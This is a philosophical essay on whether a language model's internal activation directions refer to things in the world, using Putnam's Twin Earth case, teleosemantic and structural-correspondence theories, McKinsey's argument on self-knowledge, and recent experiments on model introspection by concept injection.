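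These conditions apply only to inherited words. Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a new name by describing the thing it names, and users could then adopt it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism has trouble with such new reference, because no earlier text used the name for that thing. They say the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions explains such cases more simply. They take this as evidence for the hypothesis, at least for anyone who thinks a system can have such attitudes because of patterns in its behaviour.

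## What could fix the referents of a model's internal states?

A direction in a network's activations can't inherit a referent from earlier users the way the name "Peano" might, because nobody ever wrote it down or taught it to anyone. If the direction that researchers labelled "water" is about a liquid, something else has to connect the two. Philosophers have proposed several such connections for brain states and have recently begun to apply them to language models.

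The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever regularly causes it. A brain state would then be about dogs because seeing a dog sets it off. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why Jerry Fodor rejected this. In poor light a horse may set off the same state, and we would like to say that the state then misrepresents the horse as a dog. But if the state is about whatever regularly causes it, it represents dogs *or* horses in poor light, so it represents the horse correctly. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also regularly cause the state, so regular causation doesn't explain why the state is about the dog rather than either of them.

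The "water" direction has the same problems. Its activity correlates with the liquid Earth's writers described, but also with their beliefs about it, the word "water", and the words that usually surround that word.

### Information and function

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI program could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He compared the programs of his day to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains symbols only with more symbols. His solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask Harnad's question about the vectors inside a language model. They reply to his solution that it only links one kind of representation to another, and doesn't explain how the sensory representations are about the world.

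One answer is that a state refers to a thing if it meets two conditions. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information, which gives it the function of doing so. In this sense, the heart's function is to pump blood, because the pumping of past hearts explains why animals still have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise doesn't explain why animals still have them. Philosophers call theories that tie content to function teleosemantic. These theories offer a solution to the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state that both dogs and horses can set off means "dog" rather than "dog or horse". If learning preserved the state because it helped in finding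 dogs, the state malfunctions when a horse sets it off.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that receives only text can meet the information condition indirectly, because people who have interacted with the world wrote the text. As with Luke and Peano, the connection can run through other people. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) sees a significant hurdle for this kind of proposal. People often write about absent, past or imaginary things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This would be a serious problem if the model's state had to signal that coconuts are present, but it matters less if the state carries information about what coconuts are like, since texts are a fairly good guide to that.

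The selection condition is harder to meet. During pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model succeeds only by giving a high probability to the right next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this standard is internal to language, but argue that some models acquire further functions that involve the world.

Their main argument concerns later training on human preferences. Imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the weights to reduce

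L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] ),

where x is the question, y₊ the answer the judges preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this stage of training, β is a positive constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Reducing L makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If a hidden state persists because it helps the model give true answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude, its function is to track the facts that make them true. It keeps that function when the model gets something wrong, just as a failing heart is still supposed to pump.

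One difficulty is that the formula includes the judges' choice of y₊ but not the facts, and judges can only prefer what they *believe* to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney". So perhaps the function of the model's states is to track the judges' opinions. An example that Williams takes from Nicholas Shea's work suggests a reply. Frogs snap at any small black thing that flies past, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, and nutritious. Similarly, the judges' preferences may have favoured certain states because the answers they produced were usually true. This is plausible for subjects that the judges can check, but much less so where a whole community is mistaken.

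Grindrod has objected that models are already impressive without preference training, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their states are about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having states about things are separate matters, since quite simple organisms have states with content. That answers the objection as he put it, but some of the oddity remains. Preference training may barely alter a direction that pre-training has already built, but on this view the direction could start to be about water at that point.

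Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough to fix what a model's internal states refer to. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on records of moves in the game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they altered the activations so that an opponent's disc became the player's own, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The directions therefore helped produce the output, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think these directions had acquired the function of tracking the board.

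The example supports externalism less than it appears to, because the record of moves completely determines the position on the board. Any two models that received the same record would be tracking the same position, even if people on Twin Earth made their discs from a different material. Most of what people write about doesn't follow from the text in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to produce such functions in ordinary language models only in limited domains.

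### Why structure comes cheap

A map of a city represents it partly because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places. Some philosophers think that inner states can represent in the same way. In a rat's brain, "place cells" are most active when the rat is in particular locations, and the cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain uses these links to find the shortest path.

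More exactly, a structural correspondence is a pairing f of internal states with outside things such that

R(a, b) holds if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) holds,

where R is a relation between the states and S a relation between the things. Language models have many such correspondences. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave colour words to BERT and two other models that had learned only from text, and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

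The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any two sets of the same size can be said to share a structure. For example, we can pair ten colour vectors, related by R, with any ten objects, such as the contents of a kitchen drawer. If we define S to hold between two objects exactly when R holds between their paired vectors, the two structures match perfectly. Requiring S to be a natural relation, such as distance, would rule out made-up relations but not coincidental matches. Williams imagines that the distances between points in a frog's neural activation space happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents the asteroids.

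Williams therefore follows Shea in requiring that the system *exploit* the correspondence. First, processing inside the system must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. If your neurons differed slightly in colour, the differences might mirror something outside, but they would fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success at its tasks must depend on how closely the internal relation matches the outside one, which excludes the asteroids.

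There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave models a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, and without it the model would have printed "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added this vector where the model was about to name a different country, it could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". In 37% of cases the intervention had no effect, and in many others it raised the capital's rank among the possible next tokens without putting it first.

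The model apparently uses a relation between vectors. But the word "Beijing" is regularly related to the word "China" in texts, just as the city is to the country, and the experiment doesn't show which of these relations the model's success depends on. Williams asks what would happen if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would then be wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

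Williams thinks that a model's training history determines its task. A model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, whereas training on human preferences can add the task of telling the truth. Even a model with only pre-training might exploit a correspondence between its internal states and the world to produce probable text. For example, it might imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the real capitals and then introducing errors.

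An experiment could test this by changing a model's activations to match either real geography or word statistics more closely, and comparing how the two changes affect the model's success. It would need cases where geography and word statistics differ, as they probably do for Australia, whose name may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from the values that went with its real latitude and longitude, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test the alternative based on word statistics. They also judged their models by whether the answers were true. By Williams's standard, they should have used how probable the answers were, because the models had only been through pre-training.

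### What anchors "high risk"

Many simpler systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and Cappelen and Dever base an account of content on this. In *Making AI Intelligible* they imagine a network called SmartCredit, which rates loan applicants and has rated Lucie as high risk. Kripke's theory of names doesn't apply to SmartCredit without changes, because the network has never named anything and has no intention to use names as earlier speakers did. Cappelen and Dever regard naming and intending as particular to how humans refer to things, and look for a more general pattern that a machine could share. They warn against generalising too far, because the claim that *some* relation to the environment fixes content would be too vague to be useful.

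*Making AI Intelligible* suggests that training anchors SmartCredit's outputs to the property of being high risk, much as naming anchors a word to what it names. People had marked thousands of old cases as high or low risk, and a scoring function rewarded the network for agreeing with them.

The disjunction problem recurs here. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The network's output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if its content is fixed by what the marked cases actually have in common, but "high risk" if its content is fixed by what Pat meant. The second answer is more sensible, but it makes the content depend on somebody's intentions, as the content of a calculator's display does.

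The choice of scoring function raises a similar question. Let p be the probability that the network gives to an applicant's being high risk, and let a be 1 if the label is "high risk" and 0 otherwise. Two common penalties are

Brier: (p − a)²
log-loss: −[a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)].

If the network lowers p from 0.01 to 0.001 for someone who really is high risk, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2% and the log-loss by 50%. Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. Cappelen and Dever describe two versions of their theory, each tied to one of these penalties. If SmartCredit makes its worst mistakes about bitcoin speculators, its output means "high risk" on one version and "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk for some other reason" on the other. They propose choosing the version that would give us, the interpreters, more knowledge, which depends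 partly on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them at all.

So it seems a bank could change what the network's output is about by changing its lending policy. That may be acceptable for a rating that exists to serve the bank, but it is harder to accept for a state hidden inside the network. Cappelen and Dever say that explaining the content of such states is a further, harder task. Nobody labels examples for the "water" direction in a language model. The nearest thing to a label is the next token, which would suggest the direction is about a word.

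The content might also be something that no human has a word for. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that sifts hospital records, traffic data and weather reports to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It picks out some patients, a flock of migrating birds and an area of high pressure as instances of a single cause, and we can't see what they have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take this possibility seriously, because a model's training is so unlike anything in human life (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post with the same title as their paper). If they are right to take it seriously, "water" might be a poor label for the direction on both planets.

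### Profiles instead of hooks

All these theories look for a link between one internal state and one thing outside. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this is too simple even for people. We judge that someone is talking about Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, accept correction, and tell the city apart from Paris, Texas, because we can't inspect their mental images. Rhee calls the organised set of such descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections a referential profile. Context determines which parts are used, so a question about capitals and a question about the Louvre draw on different parts of the profile for "Paris".

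In a language model, the profile would be spread over a great many weights. Part of Rhee's explanation is the way the prediction error L changes with the score z_v that the model gives to each possible next token v:

∂L/∂z_v = p(v) − 1 if v is the token that actually came next, and p(v) otherwise,

where p(v) is the probability that the model gave to v. Each training step pushes up the score of the actual token and pushes down all the others, most of all those the model had thought likely. A text that continues "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" therefore also makes "Berlin" less probable there. Over many texts, the weights come to reflect a large network of contrasts between Paris and other places.

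This account helps explain how a model could distinguish two cities with the same name, which a causal chain leading back to each city doesn't explain. It is less helpful for determining which thing a profile is about. The paired models have exactly the same profile for "water", including every weight. Rhee says that any reference in a language model derives from human dealings with the world, so a difference in reference between the two models would have to come from those dealings.

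### Moving a state between models

Researchers have found that large models tend to organise their activations in similar ways, and some have proposed that this is because the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity between two models doesn't determine what either of them represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the reported similarity disappeared once they accounted for larger models producing more matches by chance.

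Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested whether a state from one model could function in another. A small network learned to translate the middle-layer activations of one model into those of a second. On 20 new questions, for three pairs of models, the translated state was closest to the second model's own state for the same question 45% to 50% of the time. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, and a fourth pair did no better than that.

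The experiment then inserted the translated state into the second model while it continued the bare prompt "Answer:", and measured whether the resulting text, up to 25 tokens long, was closer to the original question than to the other 19. For states moved from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, this worked in 7 of 30 attempts, three for each of ten questions, and in none when the inserted state came from an unrelated question. It never worked for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the state. Cárdenas Piepereit describes the positive result as the transfer of a vehicle, not of meaning.

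The positive result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but even a perfect result would not settle what the models' states refer to. The paired models don't need a translator, because an activation from Earth's model would work in the other model exactly as that model's own activations do, whether or not the two models' states are about the same liquid.

### Twins, a chance copy and a retrained model

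Besides the paired models, two other cases help distinguish these theories. The first is Swamp LLM, Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of Davidson's Swampman. Engineers set a new network's starting weights at random and, by an extraordinary coincidence, get exactly the weights of a fully trained model. In the second case, engineers take Earth's model to Twin Earth and continue training it on texts and feedback from people there. Only Swamp LLM comes from the literature, so most of the verdicts below are extrapolations from the theories.

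| What fixes the referent | "Water" in the paired models | "Water" in a chance copy | "Water" after retraining on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural correspondence alone | Same, since each model's states correspond equally well to both liquids | Same as in the original | Same, unless training changes the structure |
| A correspondence that the model exploits | Different only if success depended on the liquids themselves | Nothing, since no training has given it a task | Depends on what the new training rewards |
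| Information and function | Different, if the function is to track a particular liquid | Nothing, until it learns | Shifts towards XYZ |
| Anchoring by labelled training | Different, if what the labellers mean counts | Nothing at first | Unsettled |
| Referential profile | Same profile with different sources | The same dispositions without a human source | Changes gradually as new texts come in |

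Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the states of Swamp LLM represent nothing. The states have no causal connection with the world, and no process selected them for anything, so there is no basis for calling some of the model's outputs correct and others incorrect. Shea takes a similar view of Swampman, but adds that Swampman would acquire states with content once he began to learn from his successes and failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief further training would begin to give Swamp LLM's states content.

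They also consider two models with identical weights. One reached them through pre-training followed by preference training, and the other reached them by luck through pre-training alone. Both models have any content that comes from pre-training, but only the first has content that comes from preference training.

Many people will find it hard to believe that a chance copy represents nothing, since it would answer every question exactly as the original does. But this view does at least explain why an ordinary copy is different. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a network that learned to recognise ducks in Oslo is still about ducks when someone emails it to Austin. They leave the question open, but the natural answer is yes, because the copy's weights result from the training in Oslo. A file that had the same numbers by chance would have no such link to the training.

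Moving Earth's model to Twin Earth shouldn't by itself change what its states are about, any more than a change of capital in Poland would make "Warsaw" mean Kraków. It is harder to say how much retraining would change what they are about. If the new texts closely resemble the old ones, the weights may hardly change. On a theory based on selection, the referent could change anyway, since the direction would now persist because it succeeds with texts and judges on Twin Earth. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might become better at finding cancer than its trainers were, discover a more useful medical category, or start tracking some unimportant feature of the blood. They think an externalist has to say which of these changes preserve the referent, and that simply applying Kripke's theory won't answer this.

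Teleosemantics alone doesn't settle the case of the paired models in Putnam's favour, because the answer depends on how specific functions are. Suppose that the "water" direction persisted through training because it helped the model to deal with passages about a drinkable liquid that falls as rain. That explanation holds on both planets. The texts don't reflect the chemical difference, so it can't explain why training kept the direction. On Shea's account, as Williams presents it, a state's task depends on the properties that explain why the disposition persisted. This seems to favour giving the two directions the same content, something like "the drinkable liquid that falls as rain". An externalist can reply that the liquid that played this role on Earth was always H₂O, and that the function is to track H₂O, not anything else that behaves like it.

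The externalist has a better case with particular things, such as cities. Since the archives match, writers on Twin Earth also have a city called "London", but it is not our London. If a direction's function is to help a model give true answers about London, the truth of those answers depends on our London for Earth's model and on Twin Earth's London for its twin. McKinsey's conceptual reading also worked better for names than for "water".

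Swamp LLM, a chance copy of a trained model, makes it harder to find a nontrivial form of externalism. If every representation needs a history of selection, the copy doesn't represent even open brackets, although the trained model does and the copy has a direction that responds to them. By the duplicate test, every representational state is then wide, because the copy lacks it. This shows only that a state needs some history in order to represent anything, which doesn't distinguish representing London from representing a bracket.

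The paired models avoid this problem because both have been through training. Their training histories differ in the cities and liquids that people wrote about, but not in the brackets or the Othello moves. So under a theory that requires function, exploitation or anchoring, the content of some states can depend on outside things while the content of others does not. Experiments could partly settle how many states depend on outside things. If experiments like those Williams proposes showed that a model's answers about London depended only on the statistics of words, even its "London" direction would have the same content on both planets.

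## Can an AI system know what its own states are about without looking outside?

No test on the weights reveals whether a model's "water" direction is about H₂O or XYZ. One might expect the model to know this better than its testers, because people seem to know their own thoughts better than others do. Oscar doesn't have to look around to find out that he is thinking about water. McKinsey used this ordinary assumption to argue against the conceptual reading of externalism, and the same argument can be tried on a language model.

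### Oscar in his armchair

McKinsey argues that these claims can't all be true:

1. Oscar can know without investigation that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. His thinking this conceptually implies some fact about the outside world, such as that water exists or that people in his community have come across it.
3. Nobody can know that outside fact without investigation.

McKinsey defines knowledge without investigation as what a person can know just by thinking. It includes introspection, logic and mathematics, but not perception. If Oscar could know his thought in this way, and the thought implied that water exists, he could deduce that water exists just by thinking, which McKinsey considers absurd.

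The argument needs one further principle. Write K(p) for "Oscar can know p without investigation". Then

if K(p), and p conceptually implies q, then K(q).

The principle fails for metaphysical entailment, so externalists can avoid the conflict by adopting the metaphysical reading. But McKinsey thinks this makes their view trivial.

Many critics thought that Oscar would also have to know by reflection that his thought has this implication, but McKinsey denies it. In his example, Laura is thinking that George is inarticulate. She can't know by reflection alone that her thinking this implies that George exists, because that claim is about George. But she can know the general rule that if one thing bears a relation to another, the other exists. If she could also know by reflection that she was having this thought about George, she could conclude that George exists without ever having seen or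 heard of him.

### Which claim to give up

McKinsey gives up the claim that people can always know by reflection what they are thinking. He holds that they can know by reflection only the properties that individuate a thought, and he infers that those properties must all be narrow. On his view, Laura can know by reflection that she is having a thought of a certain kind, but not that it is about George.

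This concession leaves more of ordinary self-knowledge intact than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on externalism and self-knowledge, Alex Byrne distinguishes privileged access (being in a better position than others to know one's own mind) from peculiar access (having a special way of knowing it). McKinsey's argument threatens only peculiar access. Laura may still be the best person to ask whom she has in mind, even if her answer relies on having met him.

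Burge maintains that people can know what they are thinking by reflection. The encyclopedia illustrates his view with the judgment "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Oscar can't make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, so it is true whenever he makes it. The judgment takes its content from the thought it contains. When his twin uses the same words, his judgment contains a thought about XYZ and is also true.

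Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep and he lives there for years without noticing. Externalists usually say that his word "water" gradually comes to apply to XYZ. Oscar can't tell by reflection that his thoughts have changed, but Burge denies that Oscar must be able to tell the old thoughts from the new ones to know what he is thinking. Most externalists who defend self-knowledge accept that it doesn't include this ability.

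Burge's point explains how Oscar can be right about his thought without checking the liquid. But it covers only what he is thinking at that moment, not whether he believes it. It also doesn't prevent McKinsey's deduction. If Oscar knows his thought in Burge's way, and the thought conceptually implies that water exists, he can still deduce that water exists. To block the deduction, Burge has to deny the implication, as he does when he allows that someone could think about water in a world without any.

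Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept the premises for the sake of argument but deny that Oscar's justification for them carries over to the conclusion. An argument can be valid and have justified premises without giving anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion, as when the conclusion is itself one of the premises. Davies and Wright think Oscar's deduction has a similar fault, because an externalist who seriously doubted that water exists would also have to doubt that Oscar was having a thought about water.

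Wright adds that people are entitled to trust their judgments about their own thoughts by default, as they trust their eyes, until they have a reason for doubt. Several critics, including Jessica Brown, reply that this brings back the absurd result, because if Oscar may assume by default that water exists, he is justified in believing a fact about the outside world without any observation. The reply seems right about Wright's version. Davies can avoid it by taking no position on whether the conclusion has such a justification, but then he has explained only why the deduction is useless to Oscar.

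### What counts as investigation for a model

A language model with no tools or web access can correctly answer whether water exists. If "investigation" means gathering new information while answering, the model doesn't need any, so the third claim is false of it and the conflict disappears. But by that standard, a model could know most of an encyclopedia without investigation. Oscar can also remember in his armchair that there are rivers, and nobody thinks he knows this just by thinking, because he or someone else once had to look. In the model's case, the people who wrote the training texts made the observations.

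*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, under which a model's self-knowledge must be something that its training texts don't state and that nobody could infer from them. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their answer to a question. A model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same facts about it. By this standard, a model can't know without investigation that water exists, since anyone could infer that from the texts.

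But the standard can't exclude every contribution from training, because an untrained network couldn't process the question. Philosophers have a similar problem with people, who need experience to acquire concepts. Paul Boghossian and Christopher Peacocke answer that once a person has a concept, she can use it to gain knowledge without further observation. Acquiring a concept and using it to gain knowledge are harder to separate in a model, where the same weight adjustments may supply both the "water" direction and the information that water is wet.

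A model might correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training included that description, and it would do so whatever its activations were at the time. But if researchers alter the activations without changing the text, and the model's report changes to match, the report depends on the state itself.

Suppose a model could establish from its activations alone that one of its states was about water, and that being about water implied that there was some. It could then establish from its activations alone that water exists. But in Boghossian's example of Dry Earth, there are only holograms where we have water, and people mistake them for a liquid. If they wrote texts that matched ours string for string, engineers there could train a third model with the same weights as the paired models. It would reach the same conclusion by the same computation, but the conclusion would be false.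 If the implied fact were only that a community of writers had existed, Swamp LLM would wrongly conclude that one had. So the argument still leads to an absurdity when the thinker is a model, provided that models can know things at all.

For anyone who doubts that they can, there is a version about information. Suppose that someone flips a coin to choose one of the paired models. Let C be the liquid that its "water" direction is about, assuming that the directions differ in this respect, and let R be whatever the model prints about itself in response to a fixed prompt. The two models give every possible report with the same probability, so

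I(R; C) = 0 bits,

where I, the mutual information, measures how much learning R reduces our uncertainty about C. A report that always revealed the liquid would provide one bit. This result is weaker than McKinsey's conclusion, and Burge could accept it, because Oscar's reports don't distinguish the two liquids either.

### Looking for access to internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in October 2025, tested whether models could detect and identify concepts added directly to their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it detected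 one and what it was about, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even when the concept was injected at the right layer and strength. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. These controls make it hard to dismiss the successes as guesses.

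In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) got a much more negative result from eight smaller models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. He altered part of a model's computation, asked the model whether anything had changed, and compared its answers with those from sham trials, in which he altered nothing. He measured detection with AUROC, the probability that an altered trial gets a higher detection score than a sham one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials.

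The activations nevertheless contained the information. A simple classifier reading them could tell, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, whether Ferrara had intervened. A model that he fine-tuned for the task classified all 200 test trials correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence varied enough to detect the intervention with an AUROC of 0.647. The smaller models may therefore lack a reliable route from the altered state to the answer. These results are not enough to conclude that larger models lack one too.

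Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that an AI system introspects only if its process for learning about its internal states is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report having a fever, but only by reading the thermometer, as anyone else could.

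Researchers tested this using temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence.

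Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, come closer to a comparison between the paired models. For pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂ that differed in grammaticality, they measured the preference in a model's own probabilities,

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

and compared it with the preference the model expressed when asked which sentence was better. They did this for 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting words.

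The paired models would be the limiting case of this comparison. Their probabilities are the same, so each model's answers would match the other's probabilities just as well as its own. Comparing these two models therefore couldn't reveal that a model's answers depend on its internal states, even if they do. Altering the states, as Lindsey did, can reveal that dependence.

### Noticing an injected concept and naming it

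In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the layer where detection was most common, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injected thought in 53.9% of usable answers, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7%. The highest rates of naming the right concept at any layer were 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

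When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to what the researchers had injected, we would expect its mistakes to be related to the right answer, as "lake" is to "ocean". Wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 43 words for injections at one layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, the model still detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that the injection then pushes them towards the right word as they write.

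Some of the detection may not be genuine either. Under one of the stronger injections, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent trials to feel as though it had hands. At many layers, it was also as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where the question about its own states produced clearly more "yes" answers.

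*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to content. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model almost always denied that a concept had been injected, but when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The mutual information between the nine injected concepts and the ones the researchers recovered rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the responses carried a fair amount of information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection might have made the right word more probable without the model recognising anything.

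A further study from Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), looked for the part of a model's state that its reports depend on. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

the average effect that a small change in the activations at position t has on the final layer at that position or a later one, t′. The average covers a thousand prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. A state that lies along the direction for "Rugby" tends to make the model print "Rugby" at some point, though not necessarily next.

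In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", but when they swapped its "Soccer" component for a "Rugby" one, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. The researchers then took concept vectors like Lindsey's and split each into two parts, a combination of a few token directions like those for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and a remainder. Swapping only the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although the remainder accounted for about 93% of the vector's variance.

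They also injected token directions while the model was reading the question about injected thoughts, and wrote the start of its answer, which claimed to have detected one. The model usually completed the answer by naming the injected concept. When they injected "lightning", the word became likely only where the model had to name the thought, rather than throughout the answer. But because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, this experiment tests only whether the model can name an injected thought, not whether it can detect one.

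*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the wider literature on privileged access and calls the results "mixed". For models of this size, the evidence that some reports depend on internal states is fairly strong. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports this claim by changing hidden states and the injection position while keeping the visible text fixed. The evidence that models recognise which concept was injected is weaker.

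### The same report on both planets

Even a perfect score in these experiments wouldn't show that a model had access to wide content. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a version of Lindsey's prompt, includes the instructions for the language model that marked the answers. Under those instructions, an answer identifies the injected thought if it names the injected word or a closely related concept. The word the researchers used to make the vector therefore determines the correct answer.

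"Water" is one of Lederman and Mahowald's 821 words. If researchers on Earth and Twin Earth inject the "water" vector into the paired models, both models will print the same report, such as "I detect a thought about water," and the judges on each planet will mark it correct. The report shows that the model responded to the "water" vector and not the "bread" vector, which is a difference between vehicles. A model that only notices something unusual and guesses "apple" has even less access, since it hasn't distinguished one vehicle from another.

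To test access to wide content separately, researchers would need to check whether reports differ between two states that have the same vehicle but different contents. In the paired models, the reports can't differ. The experiments were designed to find out whether reports depend on internal states at all, so this isn't a defect in them. It also doesn't put models at a special disadvantage, because Oscar would fail the same test if he had been moved in his sleep.

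A model's report could still be true in the way Burge describes, by sharing the content of the state it reports. But the word "water" in the report and the "water" direction would have to be about the same thing, and they might not be. On the accounts of reference considered earlier, the word may get its referent from a community of speakers, while the direction gets its content from what training selected it to do. Suppose a company moves Earth's model to Twin Earth and uses it there for years without retraining it. If the model's words came to refer to the same things as its new users' words, "I am thinking about water" would mean that it was thinking about XYZ, though its direction was still about H₂O. Oscar's judgment can't be false in this way, because the thought it ascribes to him is part of the judgment.

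A model's report would have Burge's guarantee if the direction itself supplied the content of the word. But for Lindsey, introspection requires more than translating a state directly into language. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. His example of a model that falls short is one that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because researchers have stimulated neurons that make it print that word. Burge's guarantee doesn't require this representation, so a report could have the guarantee and still fail Lindsey's test. A model could also pass the test without being able to tell H₂O from XYZ.
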